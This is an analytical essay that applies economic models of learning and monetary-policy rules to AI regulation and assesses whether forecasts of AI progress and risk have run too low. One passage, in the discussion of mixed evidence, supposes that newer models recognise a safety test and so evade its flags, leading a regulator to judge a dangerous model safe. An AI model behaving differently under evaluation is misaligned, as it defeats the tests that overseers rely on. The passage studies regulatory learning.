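The difference rule did worse than the level rule in the first table because the central bank there knew the natural rate, and the difference rule ignored that information. Difference rules also tend to overshoot, with inflation falling below target before it settles. They are worth using when the level is hard to estimate and the change is easy to see. In *Imperfect Knowledge and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy* (2008), Orphanides and Williams modeled an economy where the public is learning and natural rates are uncertain, and both simple rules again clearly beat the policy designed for perfect knowledge.

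For AI, the unobservable level would be something like the capability at which models become too dangerous to release, and a rule based on levels needs an estimate of that capability. A difference rule might instead tighten security requirements when serious incidents exceed a target rate or a new model is much more capable than the last, and relax them when incidents fall.

But even a difference rule needs one thing that policymakers can observe reliably. Inflation statistics come out every month, and a central bank would see from them that its interest rate was wrong. A regulator gets no such regular signal from rare catastrophes. A difference rule could therefore work for frequent harms like fraud or small cyberattacks, but it could work for catastrophes only if near misses came first and somebody recorded them.

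### Persistence and promises

Some research is less critical of policies designed for an informed public. In *Inflation Expectations, Adaptive Learning and Optimal Monetary Policy*, Gaspar, Smets and Vestin (2011) studied a public that estimates how persistent inflation is. If inflation has usually faded quickly, people expect it to do so again, and the next shock does less damage.

They compared two policies, both designed for rational expectations. Under the first, the central bank responds to each shock once and then stops. Under the second, it keeps responding after the shock, which lasts only one quarter, and each quarter's response is about two thirds the size of the last. The second policy is best for a central bank that can commit in advance, because people who know it will keep responding expect lower inflation straight away.

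When the public is learning, the one-off policy produces a loss of 1.37, where 1 is the loss from the persistent policy with an informed public. It also sometimes makes people's estimates of persistence explosive. The persistent policy produces a loss of 1.11, and the best possible policy, which takes full account of how people learn, produces 1.09. So nearly all of the available benefit comes from continuing to respond rather than from fine-tuning the response to people's current beliefs.

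This looks inconsistent with Orphanides and Williams's finding that the best policy for an informed public does badly while the public is still learning. The difference may be partly because Gaspar and colleagues gave the central bank an easier task. In their model, the public already knows the inflation target and estimates a single number, and the central bank controls output directly instead of through interest rates. Whether a rule still works well while the public is learning seems to depend on how much the public has left to learn, and on whether it happens to learn the right lesson under that rule.

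The persistent policy also works for a different reason when people are learning. With an informed public, the bank's promise to keep responding lowers expected inflation. With a learning public, a promise by itself does nothing. Molnár and Santoro (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Policy when Agents are Learning*, make this explicit by assuming that people form their expectations as follows:

new expectation = old expectation + γ × (latest inflation − old expectation)

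Here γ is again the gain. The equation contains past inflation but no announcements, so the bank can change people's expectations only by changing the inflation they experience. Expectations then become a state variable, meaning that they depend on what the bank did in the past and that its actions today affect the expectations it will face later.

In Molnár and Santoro's model, the best policy is for the central bank to push inflation down harder than it would if it took expectations as given, and to accept a deeper fall in output. Total losses are higher at first but lower later, once people have learned to expect lower inflation. The policy reduces the overall loss by only about 2% when people learn slowly (a gain of 0.05), but by 39% when they learn quickly (a gain of 0.3).

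Molnár and Santoro also found that a central bank does much less harm by wrongly assuming that people are still learning than by wrongly assuming that they are well informed. Their comparison is with a bank that can't make binding promises, so it doesn't show how much a credible bank would lose by assuming that its promises don't affect expectations. They acknowledge that real expectations probably depend on both past events and promises.

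#### Is gradual policy good or bad?

Cai's 2025 working paper, *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, finds a new drawback to acting gradually. In the model, people can't tell temporary shocks from lasting ones and don't fully understand how their own spending affects the economy. When a temporary boost raises incomes by more than they expected, they mistake it for a lasting one and spend more, which raises incomes further.

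Cai compares a monetary policy that responds quickly with one that spreads its response over time. The two would work equally well if people had rational expectations, but the gradual policy does worse when people are still learning. They see little happening now and conclude that the central bank isn't very responsive, so their expectations drift. But an overly strong response can also destabilise the economy, because people then expect large interest-rate rises and cut back too far.

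Cai's result seems to conflict with earlier work by Orphanides and Williams, who conclude that learning calls for more inertia in policy, meaning that interest rates should depend more on their past levels. The two results are compatible if inertia can mean two things. The policies that Orphanides and Williams favour respond strongly to inflation and sustain the response. Cai's gradual policy responds weakly at first and relies on a promise of more later. A learning public sees the strong response but has no reason to believe the promise. On this reading, a policymaker should act visibly at the start and ease off slowly.

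That conclusion is also compatible with the case for adjusting gradually when a policy's effects are uncertain, but only as a compromise, because starting small protects against effects that are stronger than expected but makes it harder for the public to see that a policy exists.

### What developers would learn from enforcement

The following illustration applies this reasoning to AI. Its numbers are invented. Suppose developers think there is a 0.2 probability that the regulator will act if somebody breaks a safety rule. Each time they observe a violation, they move 10% of the way towards what they see, which is 1 if the regulator enforces the rule and 0 if it doesn't. This is Molnár and Santoro's equation with a gain of 0.1. After n enforcements in a row, the developers' belief is

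1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

The first enforcement raises the belief from 0.2 to 0.28, the fifth to about 0.53 and the tenth to 0.72. If the regulator only announces that it will enforce the rule every time, the belief stays at 0.2.

Now suppose a developer gains 1 by breaking the rule. A regulator that assumed developers were well informed might set a penalty of 1.5 and plan to impose it every time. Informed developers would comply. Learning developers would expect an average penalty of only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so they would break the rule and keep breaking it until the ninth enforcement raised their estimated chance of enforcement above two thirds.

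The regulator could instead start with a penalty above 5, which would deter developers straight away, even at a belief of 0.2. But then nobody would break the rule or see it enforced, so the belief would stay at 0.2 and the regulator could never safely lower the penalty. If developers took the lack of enforcement as a sign of weakness, their belief would fall, and even the high penalty might eventually stop deterring them.

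At a belief of 0.53, one unpunished violation lowers it to about 0.47, which undoes the effect of the fifth enforcement. At a belief of 0.9, an unpunished violation lowers it by 0.09, while another enforcement would raise it by only 0.01. A regulator with a good reputation therefore has much more to lose from leaving one violation unpunished than it can gain from one more enforcement.

The best time to enforce strictly depends on how developers learn. Suppose they estimate the chance of enforcement by giving all past cases equal weight. If their starting estimate is based on ten cases, two of which led to enforcement, five more enforcements would raise it from 20% to 47%. If it is based on a hundred cases, with twenty enforcements, the same five would raise it only to 24%. Molnár and Santoro similarly find that when people weigh all their experience equally, a central bank should be firmest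 early on, while there is little experience to outweigh. For a new AI regulator, this would mean that the first few cases do the most to build its reputation.

The assumption that announcements have no effect is deliberately extreme. AI developers employ lawyers who read new laws, and a published safety threshold may change the developers' plans before anyone enforces it. If an announcement raised the belief from 0.2 to 0.4, it would take three enforcements instead of five to raise it past 0.53. An announced target also helped in the monetary models when people believed it.

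The regulator also needs to know what developers believe. If they were well informed, it could infer their beliefs from its own policy, but while they are still learning, it has to ask. Central banks survey households and forecasters about inflation, and the simple rules that did well in Orphanides and Williams's simulations respond to expected inflation. An AI regulator could confidentially ask developers how likely they think enforcement is. Developers might answer strategically to influence the penalty, so their spending on compliance would be a useful second source.

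### Where the comparison breaks down

Monetary policy deals with many small shocks, most of which it can reverse. If a central bank raises interest rates too far, it can cut them a few weeks later. The American data behind Orphanides and Williams's model covers 143 quarters, and the public could learn a little about inflation in each one. AI regulators may face only a few decisions about dangerous releases, and one mistake could be permanent. If developers learned to comply only after nine violations, that would be tolerable for late paperwork but not for models that could help someone start a pandemic. The regulator would have to block the release of such models directly instead of relying on what developers expect.

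The simulations also leave out disasters. To stop the model from exploding, Orphanides and Williams prevented inflation, interest rates and the unemployment gap from moving more than six standard deviations from normal. They rarely needed this limit, and it makes sense for comparing ordinary policies, but it means we can't tell from the losses in their first table which rule best avoids a catastrophe.

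The participants also differ. Millions of households and firms learn about inflation, and none of them can change monetary policy alone. A handful of companies build frontier AI models, and they often know more about the risk than the regulator does. They can lobby the regulator, threaten to move abroad or test its resolve with a small violation. These companies are trying to change the probability of enforcement as well as estimate it.

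A policy's success can hide the evidence that it works. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to measure how inflation responds to a weak economy and how central banks respond to inflation. Economists still can't measure either without making further assumptions. One reason is that the better a central bank controls inflation, the weaker the link between unemployment and inflation looks in the data. Another is that, in a standard model, stability depends on how the bank would respond to events that its policy prevents, so that response never appears in the data.

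AI regulation could have both problems. If a regulator stopped every dangerous model, the data would show no relationship between dangerous capabilities and harm, and critics could argue that it had blocked those models for nothing. If its threats worked, it would have no record of carrying them out. AI regulators also have far less than seventy years of data, so they can't expect to measure the strength of their rules precisely before they have to use them.

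A regulator can still show developers how it enforces its rules without waiting for a dangerous release. It could strictly enforce smaller duties, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, where violations are more frequent and mistakes are easier to correct. This would build a reputation for strictness only if developers took those cases as evidence of how it would treat a dangerous model. They might not, because fining a company for a late report is much easier than blocking its most valuable product.

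## Which way are forecasts of AI progress and risk biased?

In a stable world, adaptive learners' errors should shrink as data accumulates. Enough AI forecasts have now come due to check whether that is happening. Experts and professional forecasters have mostly underestimated how capable AI would become. It is much less clear whether they also underestimate harm, because hardly any forecasts of harm have come due.

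### Telling bias from bad luck

A single missed forecast is weak evidence of bias. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five should happen, and each of those will look like a mistake. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, because eight independent, unbiased forecasts would all miss on the same side less than 1% of the time.

Revisions provide another test. Someone who makes full use of new information makes only errors that nobody could have predicted, so knowing how far they moved their forecast shouldn't help to predict how far it will miss. In 2015 the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed checking this with a regression:

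outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

A positive β means that when forecasters raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still, because the increase was too small. Economists call this underreaction, and they call a negative β overreaction. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) interprets a language model's economic forecasts as overreaction.

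Suppose a forecaster expects AI to score 20% on a test. New results justify a forecast of 40%, but the forecaster moves only to 30%. The revision is 10 points and the expected remaining error is also 10 points, so the slope of error on revision is 1. In general, a forecaster who moves a share k of the way has a slope of (1 − k)/k, which is zero only when k = 1. The constant α measures error that is present even when there is no news.

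A positive slope in one person's forecasts indicates underreaction, but in a group average it may only mean that information hasn't reached everyone, as *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) explains. If only half of a panel has seen an important result, the average will move about half as far as it should, even though every member reasons perfectly well. Individuals may even overreact, according to evidence cited in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field.

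The economist Roman Frydman objects in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* that the regression assumes neither the process nor people's ways of forecasting it change over time. That is a strong assumption to make about AI. The relation may also be curved. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* finds a strongly curved relation in company sales forecasts, so a single slope could mislead when the news is a breakthrough.

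For AI, though, the main obstacle is a shortage of data. The regression needs many resolved questions that people forecast at least twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. The questions are also correlated, since one better model can raise scores on every benchmark. If the errors on four questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as informative as 1.2 independent errors. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the cruder test of whether the errors share a sign.

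### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the advances AI later made.

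| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How strongly this counts against the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the experts' figures imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If a single advance would have produced all four, the chance of them all happening could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Bad luck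 could then explain the experts' record, but it would be a weak explanation for the superforecasters'.

Participants expected too much of climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore owe more to optimism than to insight.

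Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy but was no more accurate than an algorithm that extended current trends. The algorithm had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so its success doesn't show that extending trends would have worked for AI.

### The expert panel since 2025

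The tournament took place just before ChatGPT came out, so its participants could reasonably have been surprised by the progress that followed. People forecasting in 2025 had already seen several years of rapid progress. If their forecasts were still too low, that would be better evidence of a persistent bias.

The same institute began surveying such people in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which now covers more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In late 2025 the institute asked about the hardest level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI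 Research*, the test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 by solving five, four more than each of the previous leaders.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened.

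Early results like these make the bias look larger than it is. A record score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong within weeks, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until its deadline. Misses counted before the deadlines will therefore be mostly forecasts that were too low.

The panel has also revised its views upwards. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040. On the scale it used, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one point, and 11% moved down by more than one point.

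A long run of upward revisions to forecasts of AI progress would be stronger evidence of underreaction than a single one, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now. A single revision doesn't show underreaction, since people who use information well also raise their forecasts after a year of surprising progress, and nobody can yet measure the error in a forecast about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in a single year. They also report that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the agreement between methods is more persuasive than the size of any one shift.

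### Scoring the mathematics forecasts

Mathematics has produced the most startling results, but they are harder to score than they seem. In 2025, the panel estimated a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, one of which had already been solved. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

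AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within three months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

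Even so, the panel's question remains open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) hails the Riemann proof and defends the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation. The institute took seven years over the one problem it has recognised as solved. The panel's low figure for 2030 may therefore be partly a forecast of how quickly the institute acts. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a solution by 2028, and a 40% chance that such a solution would be recognised by 2030, would have answered 20%.

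Giving an event a 60% chance is not a failed forecast if the event then happens, but forecasters did get the timing wrong. Around November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that someone would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. The date for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late, though only 21 people had contributed to that forecast.

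One panel member came closer. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project, put the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months after the remark. Mayland suspected that some other panellists hadn't seen it. If so, the panel's median was too low because the information hadn't spread, which is the innocent reason described above. But one accurate remark from the head of an AI company doesn't make such remarks reliable.

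Specialists were surprised too. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see in his lifetime. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. If that was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, as it may well have been, nobody had more than three months' warning.

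### Forecasters who came close

Not all forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
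| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. Seven independent coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so this record does not show a general bias. Some respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because developers work hard to improve their scores on it. On Cybench, some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny.

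The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey used an outdated baseline. It quoted a total of $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual result, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

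The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. If the three were independent, these probabilities imply a 12% chance of that happening. Only the weapons forecast looks poor. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

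The AI Digest's respondents were hardly typical. Most followed it online, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The median expert on the institute's panel, answering in spring 2026, did not expect even an easier milestone, limited to non-physical work, until 2050. Low forecasts thus seem to be a habit of particular groups rather than an unavoidable part of predicting AI. But the respondents' success in forecasting 2025 does not mean they must be right about 2030, because those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

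### AI systems as forecasters

Asking AI systems for forecasts instead of people may not avoid bias. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models were good at identifying the method that would make an advance possible, and the best model chose correctly from four options 79% of the time. But they were no better than chance at predicting whether a described advance would happen, and answering "no" every time would have beaten all of them. They were also overconfident, and every model predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 5 months to 3 years depending on the model.

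Some of that lateness comes from the test's design, because it includes only advances that have already happened. The newest model, GPT-5.4, has training data up to August 2025, so all the later advances in its test appeared within about seven months. Suppose half of all such advances take six months and half take five years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would predict nearly three years on average, and every prediction would look late in a test that contained only the quick ones. The benchmark-score forecasts in the 2022 tournament don't have this problem, because the organisers fixed the questions and the date in advance.

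In an anecdote from August 2026, a research version of Claude found an unexpected result about prime numbers, but its first outputs expressed doubt about the finding, and it completed the work only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggested that the model, "like many of us", underestimates the rate of AI progress. A model trained on old text about what AI can't do could easily have picked up that bias, but a single case can't establish that it did.

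### Does more capability than expected mean more risk?

Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the danger. Harm also depends on how people and models use an ability and on how well defences hold, and forecasters can be too pessimistic about both.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) separately estimates the speed of AI progress and the risk of catastrophe at each speed. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If, for simplicity, these are the only two possibilities, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If the true chance of rapid progress is 60%, the risk is 6.8%, nearly twice as high. But if the experts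 have also overestimated the danger in both cases by a factor of two, which nobody has the data to rule out, the true risk is 3.4%, slightly below the forecast.

Biological weapons offer the best case for linking bias in forecasts of AI progress to bias in forecasts of risk. In a July study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters judged that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. By their own reasoning, then, they had been underestimating the current risk. No epidemic has occurred that could test whether the estimate of "two to five times" is right.

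Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been both too high and too low. The clearest overestimate is the AI Digest survey's forecast of public concern, which was about three times too high. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety fears to raise public concern in 2025. But public concern isn't itself a harm, and OpenAI's danger ratings, which rose more than expected, measure what models can do rather than the damage they have done.

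None of these records includes a forecast of actual damage from AI that has come due and proved too high. This is only weak evidence against alarmism, because most such forecasts have distant deadlines. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. An early disaster would support those figures, but the absence of one couldn't count fully against them until 2050. Forecasts of the worst catastrophes will be hard to judge even at their deadlines. The median expert's chance of one by 2030 is 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, and reaching 2030 without one would be consistent with either figure. Predicted harm may also fail to occur because people acted on the warning.

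Cybercrime losses will provide a quicker check. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. These totals include crimes unrelated to AI, so a high figure wouldn't show that AI was responsible, but a figure well below $25 billion would be evidence against the panel's forecasts.

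The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the long-term danger. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so a good short-term record gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, whether high or low.

Underestimating capability also means underestimating benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the panel's summer 2026 survey expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. In the small example, faster progress than expected can raise the benefit b as well as the damage d and the probability of danger µ. A regulator that learns its capability forecasts were too low must therefore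 re-estimate all three to know whether its rules were too loose or too strict.

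## How does a lasting bias change the best policy?

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, a regulator that relies on them makes the same error, and more data may not correct it. The best response to a lasting bias depends partly on who has it, since the same optimism can justify a tighter rule when one group holds it and a looser rule when another does. The regulator can correct its own beliefs directly, but it can only influence how developers and investors act on theirs.

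### Wrong priors and misread evidence

If a regulator's prior odds of danger are c times too high and it reads all the evidence correctly, then at any later time

regulator's odds = c × correct odds

The factor c never shrinks, but it matters less as the danger becomes less likely. With c = 3, the regulator puts the probability at 43% when it should be 20%, and at 2.9% when it should be 1%. The second error doesn't change the decision if the harm has a cut-off of 25%, but if the cut-off is 1%, the same bias can still reverse the decision by turning 0.5% into 1.5%.

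Misreading the evidence has a different effect. If the regulator makes every likelihood ratio m times too high, then after n pieces of evidence

regulator's odds = mⁿ × correct odds

The error in the logarithm of the odds is now n × ln m, which grows with every new piece of evidence. A regulator that treats each flag's likelihood ratio of 4 as 2 understates the odds by a factor of 2 after one flag and 32 after five. Five flags would still raise its probability from 10% to 78%, instead of the correct 99%, and it would stop the model in either case. A growing error does little harm as long as all the evidence points the same way and the regulator reads that direction correctly.

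Mixed evidence is more misleading. Suppose a test used to flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Newer models often recognise the test, so it now flags only 30% of the dangerous ones, but the regulator doesn't know that. A dangerous model goes through ten independent tests and gets three flags and seven passes. The regulator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 4 for each flag and divides them by 4 for each pass, so its estimate of the risk falls from 10% to 0.04%. If it used the test's current flag rates, its estimate would rise to about 13%. Another hundred tests would probably make the regulator even more confident that the model is safe.

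Esponda and Pouzo (2014) explain in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that such a learner, who applies Bayes' rule to a fixed set of hypotheses, eventually settles on whichever fits the data best, even if all of them are false. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability the hypothesis gives it. The regulator in the example considers only flag rates of 80% and 20%, so it settles on 20%, which is closer to the true rate of 30%. In their formula for the posterior, the prior is a constant, while the evidence has an exponent that grows with the number of observations. Enough informative evidence therefore outweighs a bad prior, but it can't lead the regulator to 30%, a rate it never considered.

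### How many years a bias costs

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner starts with the right prior of 20%. Their paper doesn't consider a biased planner, so the table shows the results of solving their adoption formula again with a biased belief. It covers the case where the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and assumes that no disaster occurs and that the planner gets everything else right.

| Planner | Starting belief | First sector adopts | All sectors have adopted |
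|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds cut to a third | 8% | Year 10 | Year 29 |
| Right prior | 20% | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| Prior odds tripled | 43% | Year 29 | Year 59 |
| Right prior, counts each quiet year twice | 20% | Year 13 | Year 26 |
| Right prior, counts each quiet year as half | 20% | Year 24 | Year 69 |

A planner who starts with tripled odds reaches full adoption 16 years late. This delay is shorter than the 22 quiet years it takes to cut the odds to a third, because the new technology improves in the meantime and the planner accepts a higher risk for a bigger gain. The optimist reaches full adoption 14 years early, when a planner with the right prior would be using the technology in a quarter of sectors.

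The planner that gives the quiet years only half the weight they deserve as evidence starts with no error. After 44 years, its odds are three times too high, the same error as if it had started with the tripled prior, and the error is still growing.

In this model, the optimist's haste costs society roughly 0.8 years of output at the starting level, and the pessimist's delay costs roughly 0.6. Both losses are small compared with the future output of the old technology, which is worth 50 such years. One reason is that even a biased planner adopts the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first.

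### Which error costs more

A single irreversible release has no such protection against biased beliefs. In the two-period example, releasing a model permanently is worth 1.9 × (1 − µd), where µ is the risk and d is the damage. Suppose d is 4. If the true risk is 30% but an optimistic regulator believes it is 10%, the regulator releases the model and society loses 0.38. If the true risk is 10% but a pessimistic regulator believes it is 45%, the regulator bans the model and society forgoes 1.14. The loss from pessimism in this example is three times the loss from optimism.

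With damage of 20, optimism becomes the mistake with the larger loss. An optimist who believes the risk is 2% when it is 10% loses 1.9 by releasing the model. A pessimist who makes the reverse mistake forgoes 1.14.

These figures assume that evidence comes only from use, so the only alternative to releasing the model is never releasing it. If evidence comes with time instead, a pessimist can wait one period for the answer rather than give up the model. The table shows how much each regulator loses compared with one that knows the true risk.

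| | Optimist's loss | Pessimist's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Damage 4, evidence only from use | 0.38 | 1.14 |
| Damage 20, evidence only from use | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Damage 4, evidence comes with time | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Damage 20, evidence comes with time | 2.71 | 0.26 |

A mistaken ban can lose no more than the benefits of a safe model, which are 1.9 here. The loss from a mistaken release has no such limit, because it grows with the damage. So it makes sense to err towards caution when the damage could be very large or when laboratory work will soon reveal the danger, but much less sense when the harm is moderate and only real use would reveal it.

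### How a bias keeps itself going

In Gans's two-period model of learning by doing, even a reversible trial is worthwhile only if µ is below 39%, so the pessimistic regulator, who puts µ at 45%, also blocks the trial. It then gets no evidence that could change its mind, so it blocks the trial again the next year. An optimist in the same position does get evidence, though that evidence may be a disaster.

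In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Esponda and Pouzo note that economists have long known that people can rationally end up with false beliefs when experiments are costly. An action may look best only because the person taking it has stopped updating their beliefs, so the paper proposes a stricter definition of equilibrium that accepts only behaviour that would survive some experimentation. A regulator could apply a similar check by asking what result from a small trial would change its mind, and whether its own rules allow anyone to run that trial. If one country bans an AI system, its use in other countries may still supply the missing evidence, so a national ban is less likely to preserve a false belief than a worldwide one.

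#### When more evidence doesn't help

A regulator that allows plenty of use can still go wrong if it has the wrong model of the world. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is actually independent of the last, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor does. An instructor who criticised every below-average performance would see the next one improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, and would see a similar decline after praise. Because the instructor doesn't allow for this regression to the mean, years of experience only strengthen the belief that criticism works.

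An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it tightened its rules after every bad run of incidents. The number of incidents would usually fall afterwards even if the tighter rules did nothing, and the regulator would conclude that they had worked. To find out whether they work, it would have to leave the rules alone after some bad runs, or compare developers under different rules.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to a stable belief. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a case in which beliefs never settle. Esponda and Pouzo give a version with a firm that can charge 2 or 10. The low price is better, because the firm would sell 34 units for revenue of 68, compared with 2 units for revenue of 20 at the high price. But the range of demand curves the firm considers doesn't include the true one. While it charges 2, the curve that best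 fits its sales predicts revenue of 100 at the high price, so it raises the price. Sales then fall to 2 units, the best-fitting curves predict revenue of more than 50 at the low price, and the firm cuts the price again. A regulator with the wrong model of how developers respond could swing between strict and lax rules in the same way, with each looking like a mistake soon after it came into force.

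Early luck can also determine which bias lasts. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, prove that beliefs settle under certain conditions, including a continuous range of possible actions. In one of their examples, a consumer who misunderstands the economy becomes lastingly exuberant or pessimistic, depending on what they happen to observe at first. Two AI regulators with the same wrong model might likewise settle on opposite views if their early observations differ.

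#### Overconfidence feeds itself

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018), shows that people who overrate themselves or their tools can learn the wrong lesson about the outside world. When results disappoint them, they blame outside conditions, adjust their actions to this gloomier view, get worse results and become gloomier still.

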